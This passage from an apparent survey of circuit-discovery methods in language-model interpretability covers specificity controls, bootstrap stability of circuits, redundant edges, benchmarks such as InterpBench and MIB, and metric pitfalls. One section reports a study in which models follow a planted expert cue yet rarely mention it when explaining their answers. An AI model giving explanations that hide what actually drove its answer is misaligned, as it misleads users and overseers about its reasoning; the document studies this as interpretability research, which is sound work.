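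On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features in the consensus circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Some drop was likely, because the search had chosen those features for their estimated effect on the same prompt, but even a 12-nat drop divides the probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. A consensus circuit can therefore leave out the components that produce the answer.

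Features aren't always specific to one task either. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) removed groups of features linked to particular tasks. Removing the groups for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100% in most cases, but removing the groups for changing a verb's form lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%.

### Failed localisation or shared machinery

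A small specificity gap has two plausible explanations, and both could be partly right. One is that the search failed to isolate the mechanism. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and addition and science questions may use different ones. Removing the block removes them all, so the tasks would appear to share a mechanism even if they used different neurons within the block. The low overlap between neuron circuits supports this explanation.

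The other explanation for the overlap is that models reuse general-purpose components across tasks, such as those that retrieve a relevant word from earlier in the prompt. In that case, a complete circuit for each task should include them, and the overlap is a real finding about the model. But the shared components can't explain how the model does addition in particular.

Earlier studies found evidence of component reuse between related tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium with Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and the model must give the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were common to both tasks. They patched only attention heads and let the MLP outputs change in response, so this overlap can't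 come from the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's shared components. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, they found essentially no overlap between the indirect-object circuit and the one for completing a date with a later year.

Overlap alone doesn't show that a head does the same job in both tasks. A stronger test is whether its role in one task predicts the effect of changing it in the other. In the indirect-object task, "inhibition heads" stop later heads from copying the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues found that these heads were also active on Colored Objects but spread their attention over all the colours, and the model was right 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

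That improvement is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Changing only the negative head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, was enough to reach 78.1%. After the intervention, the later copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the improvement or a count of shared heads.

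In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) also included an unrelated task. They found circuits in GPT-2 small for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months, then kept one circuit at a time and ablated everything else. The table shows the remaining logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
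|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The sequence circuits partly work on one another's tasks, but the indirect-object circuit fails on all three sequence tasks even though it includes every MLP block. The MLP blocks are therefore not enough to continue a sequence without the right heads. Removing a circuit can lead to a different conclusion about its specificity than keeping only that circuit, because a component that every task needs may still be useless without the other components.

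Lan and colleagues also removed the heads of each sequence circuit (about 80 to 90) from Llama 2 7B. The model then failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20% to 33% when they removed 100 random heads. They interpret this as evidence that arithmetic and sequences share circuits. But all the prompts in this experiment were related to mathematics, so the results don't rule out that the model needs these heads for any text.

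Reuse may be easier to see when tasks share operations. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as copying it, repeating it or swapping its first and last symbols. They searched for circuits by learning which activations to keep. The circuits for repeating and swapping also copied strings accurately, as one would expect, since both involve copying most of the string.

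Li and Subramani object that such studies treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. Their own EAP-IG circuits overlap even between addition and science questions. A researcher who reports a 78% overlap between related tasks should therefore also report the overlap with unrelated tasks, using circuits of the same size found by the same search. Li and colleagues found that their letter-counting heads had some effect on a task with written reports, and they likewise advise against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

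### Generic importance in a study of self-explanation

A component can score highly because disturbing it affects almost any output. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines this problem in models that explain their own answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the cue when asked to explain their choice. The study investigates whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

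The first experiments used Qwen3 1.7B, with 476 components. In the run that produces the answer, the top 24 components accounted for 91% of the effect of an earlier, more explicit cue, 2.85 times as much as random components matched by layer and type. In the run that produces the explanation, the top 24 had 2.42 times the effect of random components. Although this ratio is nearly as high, it does not by itself show that the search found where the explanation uses the cue.

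Eftekharizadeh had specified a further test in advance, using separate prompts. The effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, and the top components had to have at least twice the effect of random ones. The ratios were 0.57 and 1.85, respectively, so the signal failed both requirements.

Matching controls by layer and type can't rule out generic importance. Suppose four heads in a layer carry no information about the cue, but removing one changes the explanation by 3 units and removing any of the others changes it by 1 unit. A search would rank the first head highest, and its effect would be three times that of its matched controls. That ratio would measure how much the head matters for producing text in general.

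Patching reduces this problem because it changes only what differs between the two prompts, but a small incidental difference in an important component can still change the output. Changing the cue also had only a small effect on the explanation, shifting the model's next-word probabilities by 0.074 nats of KL divergence, so even a modest generic effect could be larger.

A suitable control would also match components on generic importance, for example by their effect on an output unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh recommends such a control, but this experiment matched its random sets only on layer and type. The failed test therefore shows that the evidence was too weak, not that the top 24 components were generic. Under the study's rule, a failed control means that use of the cue is "not established", so the explanation may or may not use it.

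Another experiment separated the generic effect from the cue-specific one directly. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run and measured how far the output moved, as a fraction of the effect of really changing the cue. The output moved by 0.194 when the activations came from a run with the original cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different cue. The patch therefore moved the output by about 0.19 whichever cue it carried, and only the difference of 0.005 depended on the cue.

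Eftekharizadeh traced the large common effect to a misalignment between token positions in the two runs. After this was corrected, the difference between cues was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). The experiment can exclude a large cue-specific effect by this route, but not one of a few percent. Without the second cue, the original value of 0.194 would have looked like evidence that the model carried the reason for its answer into its explanation.

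## Repeating the search on new data, seeds and models

Most of the tests so far examine one list of components from one search. A second search, on new prompts or in another model, might give a different list. Repeating a search can have four outcomes:

- It returns the same components.
- It returns different components that do the same job.
- The same protocol succeeds again, for example by finding heads in another model that also beat random ones, but nobody checks whether the two sets of heads work alike.
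- It fails, because no components pass the tests or because the circuit doesn't explain the behaviour.

Papers often call any of these outcomes except failure a replication. Huang's copying experiment, for example, succeeded in both GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, in that the selected heads beat random heads. But only the DistilGPT2 heads were clearly specific to copying, so the two sets may well do different things.

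Separately trained models can carry out the same computation in heads with different numbers, so a search can only find the same components again within one model. Comparisons between models must be based on what the components do. A large overlap in head numbers would be suspicious. In two of Sheng and Fu's models, a tie-breaking rule made it appear that they shared eight of their top ten heads.

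### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Méloux and colleagues treat the whole circuit as a statistical estimate, as well as each component's score. Papers usually report a circuit without any measure of uncertainty.

They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date with a later year. To see how much the circuits depend on the sample, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original and sampled from its prompts with replacement, and reran the whole search on each. In a bootstrap dataset, some prompts appear more than once, and about 37% of the original prompts don't appear at all. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets, on paraphrased prompts, with different settings, and with random noise of varying strength in place of the corrupted prompt.

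In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge, measured on each prompt, often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The gradient therefore adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise, but with thousands of edges, many can score so close to the cut-off that the remaining error determines whether the search keeps them.

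The table shows how much the EAP-IG circuits changed between searches, averaged over models and tasks.

| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 have about 72% of their edges in common. Oddly, the bootstrap changed the circuits more than new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but a new dataset has sampling noise too. They also didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so the averages don't all cover the same tasks. The differences between the rows are therefore hard to interpret, though every row shows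 some instability.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two EAP-IG searches on the date task found circuits with 28 and 10 edges. The searches differed in how they combined the scores and in whether they patched with means or with corrupted activations. The circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts.

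The results for indirect objects in the same model are less informative. The circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. None of them explains the behaviour well, so their disagreement with one another matters little. The Jaccard overlap is also very sensitive for circuits this small, since swapping one edge out of six lowers it from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71.

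Méloux and colleagues recommend that every paper report the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples, along with the variation in the circuits' error rates. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8. All three averages in the table are below that. They also recommend varying the search settings and the strength of the corruption. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the overlap between circuits varied most when the noise amplitude was about 0.2.

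Repeated searches may return circuits with low overlap because the sample is too small, which more prompts would fix, or because the gradient estimates are too noisy, which exact patching would fix. The model may also contain several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. No amount of data would remove that ambiguity, even if a search with unlimited prompts returned the same circuit every time. High overlap therefore shows that a search is repeatable, but not that its circuit is the only one.

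### Different edges with the same function

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model computes. They used a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should then predict the target word.

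The task is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training text. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, with word length matched across bands, and a control condition sampled words from all four. The researchers drew three separate datasets for each condition and searched for a circuit on each. The searches produced 75 circuits in total.

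The search used ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a method by Conmy and colleagues. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time, replaces each edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the output barely changes. It uses exact patching, so errors in a gradient can't explain its results. Extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

The circuits passed the usual tests. Each one beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing any of them reduced the model's accuracy to less than 0.5%. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and this difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also larger. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

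To test whether edges selected in only one condition were specialised for that condition, Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that all five conditions had selected, which they call the universal core. If the edges found only with rare words were specialised, adding them should improve accuracy on rare words much more than on common ones.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gain on the edges' own condition | Accuracy gain on other conditions |
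|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The edges selected on one condition helped almost as much on the others. Their small advantage on their own condition was significant only under resample ablation. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so the selected edges contribute to copying. But only about 1% of them were found in all three searches on the same condition. The simplest explanation is that the model has many edges that can complete the circuit, and each search selects a different subset.

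The edges common to every search are only part of the mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, this universal core alone kept 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select.

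They also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence that the models use the same computation for each band, because the copying worked best in the last layer of three models and the third-from-last layer of the other two, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but they could still compute it differently.

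A method that never detects differences would produce the same negative result, so Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two different rules. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model whether to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a table it memorised in training. They trained ten small transformers from different random seeds, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

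The search found the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect subtler differences in a large pretrained model.

A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. Edges selected for only one band worked nearly as well on the other bands, and edges selected in most searches recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. But the circuits for rare words were not larger this time, so that finding may be specific to copying.

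### Why searches keep different edges

Two searches can find different edges even when the model and its mechanism are the same. Suppose copying always needs six particular edges, plus any four of another eight. Two searches each find the six essential edges and keep four of the other eight at random. On average, they will have two of those four in common, so they share eight of the twelve edges that appear in either circuit, a Jaccard overlap of 0.67.

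ACDC is particularly prone to finding different circuits when the search is repeated, because it keeps only one of two redundant edges and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

Gradient methods score every edge with all the others in place, so the order of removal can't affect the result. But interchangeable edges are likely to have similar scores, and small errors then determine which ones are selected. Makou and colleagues found evidence of this when they ranked ACDC's edges by EAP-IG score. The edges in the universal core ranked well inside the cut-off, while the typical edge selected under only one condition ranked beyond it. Redundancy can also lower the scores of all the interchangeable edges, so a gradient search may consistently miss them all.

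Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why circuits vary: the search is noisy, several small circuits perform equally well, or the model itself contains independent pathways for the same task. Their experiments support the first two. To establish the third, a researcher would have to remove the different circuits separately and together.

They also describe an earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which listed every possible circuit in tiny networks trained on logical functions. Even there, many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. The problem therefore doesn't come only from approximate search methods or a shortage of data.

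High overlap can also be misleading, because two searches can return the same head even though it does something different on each set of prompts. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and co-authors (2026), who found that the same head carried different internal signals for different sentence templates in the indirect-object task. Whether overlap is high or low, testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than counting shared components.

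### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Such a test has to ablate the edges that the search left out. Suppose a head has edges to three later components, and the circuit includes only one of these edges. An edge-level test keeps that edge and ablates the other two. A source-level test keeps all three, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the universal cores. In every model, accuracy was higher at the source level than at the edge level, by 22 to 85 percentage points. The difference was largest in Pythia-1.4B, where the core was about 12% accurate at the edge level and 97% at the source level. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that this core was nearly complete.

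The source-level test also makes different circuits look more alike. If two searches select different connections from the same heads, the test restores all of those heads' connections both times, so it effectively evaluates the same circuit twice. It is a reasonable test of which heads matter, but not of which connections do. Miller and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the published indirect-object circuit, which its discoverers had defined by connections but tested by heads.

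On the edge-level test in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's gave the right answer on 2% to 15% of prompts, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's. EAP-IG circuits needed two to five times as many edges to reach roughly 50% to 60%. Makou and colleagues point out that selecting edges one by one can leave them disconnected. For example, a search might keep the edge from node A to node B but drop every edge leading out of B, so the signal carried by that edge never reaches the output.

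ACDC has an advantage in this comparison because it prunes edges using the same kind of ablation as the test. The two methods agree on the main question, although their circuits overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60. Like ACDC, EAP-IG found no consistent sign of specialisation by frequency, even when its circuits were large enough to do the task reasonably well.

### A list of heads that its description didn't reproduce

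Sometimes the description of a search doesn't match what the researcher did. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives a candid example. The paper audits a method for finding attention heads that cause socially biased answers. It asks a model questions such as which of two social groups is more trustworthy, and counts the answer as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines.

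The search scores each head by how strongly its output points along a reference direction computed from the model's response, not by a gradient. It takes the 20 heads that score highest on unfair answers and drops those that are also in the top 20 for fair ones. This left ten heads in each of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

When Alam tried to rebuild the study's list of ten Qwen heads from the procedure in the paper, only three heads matched. The described procedure takes the reference direction from each head's own layer, but the saved list had used the final layer. Switching to the final layer raised the number of matches to seven. Only the saved average scores reproduced all ten.

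The choice of reference changed both which heads were selected and the effect of removing them. Removing the saved heads from Qwen raised the share of unfair answers only from 76.2% to 77.5%. Removing the heads chosen with the described reference raised it to 87.3%, with eight answers changing from fair to unfair and none changing back. The method was supposed to reduce bias, but neither removal did.

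Alam also selected heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Removing them made both models refuse less often. The effect recurred with heads chosen using the other reference, even though the new lists shared only two or three of their ten heads with the old ones. The random controls weaken the apparent evidence that different components serve the same function. In Qwen, removing three of the nine usable random sets from the same layers turned more refusals into unfair answers than removing the saved heads did. In Llama, removing the saved heads had a larger effect than removing any of the usable random sets.

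A highly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. In Qwen, head scores from two halves of the data agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.95. But they also had a correlation of −0.95 with scores that contrasted long and short answers regardless of fairness. The same pattern appeared in Llama and under several other conditions, so it seemed clear that the heads were tracking answer length.

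Alam then varied length directly by asking for brief or detailed answers. Length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores among the brief answers, while the choice of instructions explained 64% across all the prompts. The earlier checks had all agreed because length, fairness and the form of the prompt changed together in each of them, so repeating the search could not remove the confound.

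### Looking for gradients that paraphrases share

Zhang and colleagues try to make the search itself more consistent by looking for directions that weight gradients share. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, has four steps:

1. Write 100 examples of the task, each in five wordings, and compute the weight gradient for every prompt.
2. Average the five gradients for each example, which reduces the influence of any particular wording.
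3. In each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights, find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. The method uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors and orders them by importance.
4. Score each head by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the layer's attention gradients point the same way.

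The wording of a prompt can greatly affect its gradient. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance between gradients for different wordings of the same example, as a percentage of the average distance between examples. It was 13% for a simple version of subject-verb agreement, 57% for indirect objects and 81% for Colored Objects. A ranking based on one wording could therefore depend heavily on that wording. Averaging over five wordings reduces this noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, if the differences between wordings are independent.

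On the indirect-object task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. EAP-IG did equally well. Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions across twelve tasks and identified seven heads as specific to indirect objects, six of which are in the published circuit. Both results are good evidence that the shared directions contain information about the mechanism.

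However, a method can agree with a known circuit without being stable. It could find ten of the 26 heads on one set of prompts and a different ten on another, and score perfectly both times. The bootstrap test that Méloux and colleagues recommend would measure stability directly. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't depend on how a researcher designs the corrupted prompts, but they acknowledge that it does depend on the paraphrases, the 95% threshold and the grouping of weights into layers.

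### Other models and stages of training

In 2024, Tigges and co-authors followed circuits for indirect objects and for successor tasks (naming the next item in a sequence) through the training of several Pythia models. Makou and colleagues report that the study covered 300 billion tokens of training and models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components changed during training, but the algorithm stayed much the same. This is the second of the four outcomes, the same function in different components, and it suggests that an explanation of what the components do can stay correct even when different components do it.

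The comparison was at the level of heads, though, and Makou and colleagues note that it didn't test whether the changes in components made any functional difference. Their own results support a similar conclusion for copying. In all five models, heads that attend to the previous token were more common in the universal core than elsewhere. The same was true of heads with the attention pattern of induction heads in the four larger models, and in Pythia-1.4B all 25 of those heads were in the core.

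Combining results from different models can also create false patterns. Across all five models, the share of a circuit's edges in the universal core correlated at 0.96 with the size of the circuit relative to the model. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01. The models differ in both quantities, so pooling them makes it look as if one depends on the other. Comparisons across models should therefore report each model's result separately.

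### Replications by other teams

In a LessWrong post, David describes a project that rebuilt Marks and colleagues' method for finding circuits of sparse features and applied it to GPT-2 small. The project used the model's loss as the output measure and did not use corrupted prompts. In a first check, the method recovered a chain of features for words beginning with C that an earlier method had found on the prompt "Copyright (C".

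David then checked whether the circuits explained the model's predictions on five short prompts. He looked first at the top-scoring feature at the end of each circuit, reasonably assuming that if the last step makes no sense, the earlier steps can't explain much. Only two of the five features clearly promoted the word or symbol the model predicted. One promoted closing brackets after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

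The earlier steps were no clearer in those two cases. Most of the features with the strongest influence on the final feature had no obvious meaning. Some appeared in both circuits, including one for casual exclamations, although the prompts have little in common. These shared features may matter for almost any text, which is the problem that specificity tests are meant to detect.

David concludes that the method doesn't fully explain ordinary predictions. This doesn't contradict Marks and colleagues' measurements, because David used a different model and judged the circuits by whether a person could follow them. The project also covered only five prompts, and circuits for single prompts are likely to be noisier than circuits averaged over a dataset. But the result shows that a search can run correctly and pass a basic check, yet still leave the behaviour unexplained.

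David suspects that features learned separately at each point in the model are too local, and that cross-layer transcoders would work better. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that replaces the model's MLP blocks with sparse features, each of which can contribute to every later layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested this approach on GPT-2 small with the date task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied the task in 2023 and found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

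Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and traced its circuit on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, the researchers kept the 16 features with the largest attribution scores. Then, on about 100 prompts with different starting years, they measured how these features affected the logits of every possible year.

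The results partly matched the earlier study. Several features promoted larger numbers, and some also responded to large numbers in other kinds of text. But the feature with the strongest influence on the answer "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The researchers also found features for even numbers and for multiples of five, which had no clear counterpart in the 2023 results.

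Some of these differences may come from how Goodfire selected the features. One feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, the year in the prompt used for the search, and another only for years from 6 to 14. A search on a different year would presumably have returned different features. The 2023 study combined results from many prompts, and Goodfire suggests that doing the same with the transcoder might remove some irrelevant features and give a circuit closer to the original.

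## Testing the methods where the circuit is known

Goodfire's features only partly matched the 2023 study of the same task, and nobody could tell which was closer to GPT-2's actual circuit, because that circuit is unknown. In a positive control, researchers avoid this problem by planting a circuit in a model and checking whether the method finds it.

If a method misses planted circuits, its failure to find a circuit in GPT-2 is no evidence that there isn't one. Finding a circuit in GPT-2 is no evidence that it exists if the method reports circuits where nobody planted any. Makou and colleagues' transformers with two planted rules were a positive control.

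### Planting a circuit

Tracr, a 2023 tool by Lindner and co-authors, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines which head or MLP block performs each step, so the circuit is known in advance. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. A search method that works on a compiled model may therefore fail on a trained one.

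InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers trained to implement circuits chosen in advance. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified indirect-object circuit. The training procedure assigns each step of the program to a component. For example, if the program reports the fraction of x's in a string, an MLP block could mark the x's and a later head could average the marks. The procedure then penalises three kinds of error.

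- On "axx", the transformer must answer 2/3.
- If the marking block's activation comes from "xaa" while everything else comes from "axx", the program would answer 1/3, so the transformer must too.
- If the activation of a component outside the circuit comes from "xaa", the answer must stay at 2/3.

Gupta and colleagues added the last requirement to an existing training method, which had let components outside the planned circuit influence the output. They then trained the 16 main models until each one passed both patching tests on every validation example.

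Even here, the known circuit depends on the type of ablation. Components outside it can still contribute a constant that the model relies on, which is why replacing them with their means had no effect but replacing them with zero did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely the true ones.

### Scoring recovery

When the circuit is known, a researcher can count a search's mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the search keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of the model's other edges that it keeps. Suppose a model has 100 edges, 10 of them in the circuit, and a search keeps 12 edges, 8 of them correct. The true positive rate is 8/10 = 0.80, and the false positive rate is 4/90 ≈ 0.04.

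Both rates change with the cut-off. Plotting one against the other at every cut-off gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises the whole ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

A method can have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit when the true circuit is small. Suppose 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges belong to the true circuit, and 1% of the remaining edges rank above all 100 and the rest rank below them. The AUROC is 0.99, but none of the top 319 edges are in the true circuit.

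On InterpBench's 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between EAP-IG and ACDC, which tests each edge by exact patching. Plain EAP did worse. They noticed that these models have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfection. So EAP's poor result may partly reflect how the models were made.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted missed and false edges in circuits for the same 16 models and the indirect-object model. EAP-IG's circuits had an average of 2.98 wrong edges and EAP's had 3.61. About three-quarters of the errors were missed edges, so on these models an edge's absence from a circuit found with gradients is weaker evidence than its presence.

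Their own method, CircuitLasso, did about as well as EAP-IG, with 3.16 wrong edges. It records activations on ordinary prompts and uses regression to predict later components from earlier ones, without patching or gradients. In an ordinary model, such a method would probably pick up components that vary with the task but don't affect the answer. InterpBench may contain few of these, because its training pushes components outside the circuit to behave as constants on the task.

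### How planted circuits differ from learned ones

The InterpBench models are also tiny. Each performs only one task, so testing on them can't show whether a search distinguishes components specific to one task from components that every task needs, which was the main difficulty with Li and Subramani's circuits.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark still works as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such simple models won't succeed on large ones. This is reasonable for most methods, but less so for EAP if unusually small gradients caused its failure. Success on the benchmark is also only limited evidence that a method will work on larger models.

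A faithfulness score that looks reliable on planted circuits can be much less reliable elsewhere. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, faithfulness with resample ablation ranked 2.5% of pairs of EAP-IG circuits in the wrong order on ten InterpBench models, compared with 24.4% on four tasks in pretrained models. The two groups differ in their tasks as well as their models, so the planted circuits may not account for the whole gap.

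A planted circuit can also test the faithfulness score. The paper swapped some of each known circuit's components for others without changing the circuit's size. On one InterpBench task, the altered circuit got a better score than the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons with zero ablation, but in only 1.1% with resample ablation. In the zero-ablation cases where the altered circuit scored better, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the planted one.

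### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary pretrained models. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. The benchmark omits combinations of model and task where the model can't do the task well. Entrants submit circuits or edge scores, and the organisers evaluate them on private prompts. For indirect object identification, these prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

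Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. Let f(C_k) be the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, so the best score is 0. The organisers measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines.

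Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7 and a CPR of about 0.3. If a random circuit recovers nothing with half of the edges, the area under the line from f = 0 at 50% of the edges to f = 1 at 100% is 0.25. That gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly the random scores for Llama.

The scores also depend very little on small circuits, because circuits with up to 2% of the edges account for only 2% of the range. In GPT-2 small, a method whose circuits recovered nothing with 640 edges but matched the model perfectly with 1,600 or more would still have an excellent CMD of about 0.03.

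CPR has a different weakness, which is that it rewards leaving out components that oppose the right answer. A method whose circuits match the model perfectly at every size scores 1, but EAP-IG scores 2.01 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 3.70 in Gemma. CPR is useful for finding components that help with the task, but CMD better measures whether a circuit explains the model.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one InterpBench-style model with a planted indirect-object circuit. The table gives the AUROC on that model and the CMD on three pairs of pretrained model and task. All the methods listed replace activations with those from a second prompt.

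| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, indirect object, CMD | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
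| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The learned mask comes from Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, which learns every edge's probability of belonging to the circuit at once. It performs about as well as the gradient scores but needs too much memory for the larger models. Attribution patching of components does badly partly because the benchmark counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing edges, so its circuits reach the size limit quickly.

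Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings performs best on average. The results on the planted circuit don't support that ranking. There, this method has an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below plain EAP and the same as a method that only compares the directions and sizes of activations and does poorly on CMD. EAP with mean activations as replacements does better on the planted circuit (0.78) but much worse on GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.29). However, there is only one planted model, and three random draws averaged 0.44 when random scores should average 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

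Exact patching computes the effects that EAP only estimates, yet surprisingly its AUROC of 0.28 is worse than the random baseline. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Too few examples should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it, so the second explanation, or some peculiarity of this model, seems more likely. Whatever the cause, close agreement with exact patching doesn't guarantee that a gradient score finds the right circuit.

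### Selecting edges with consistent scores

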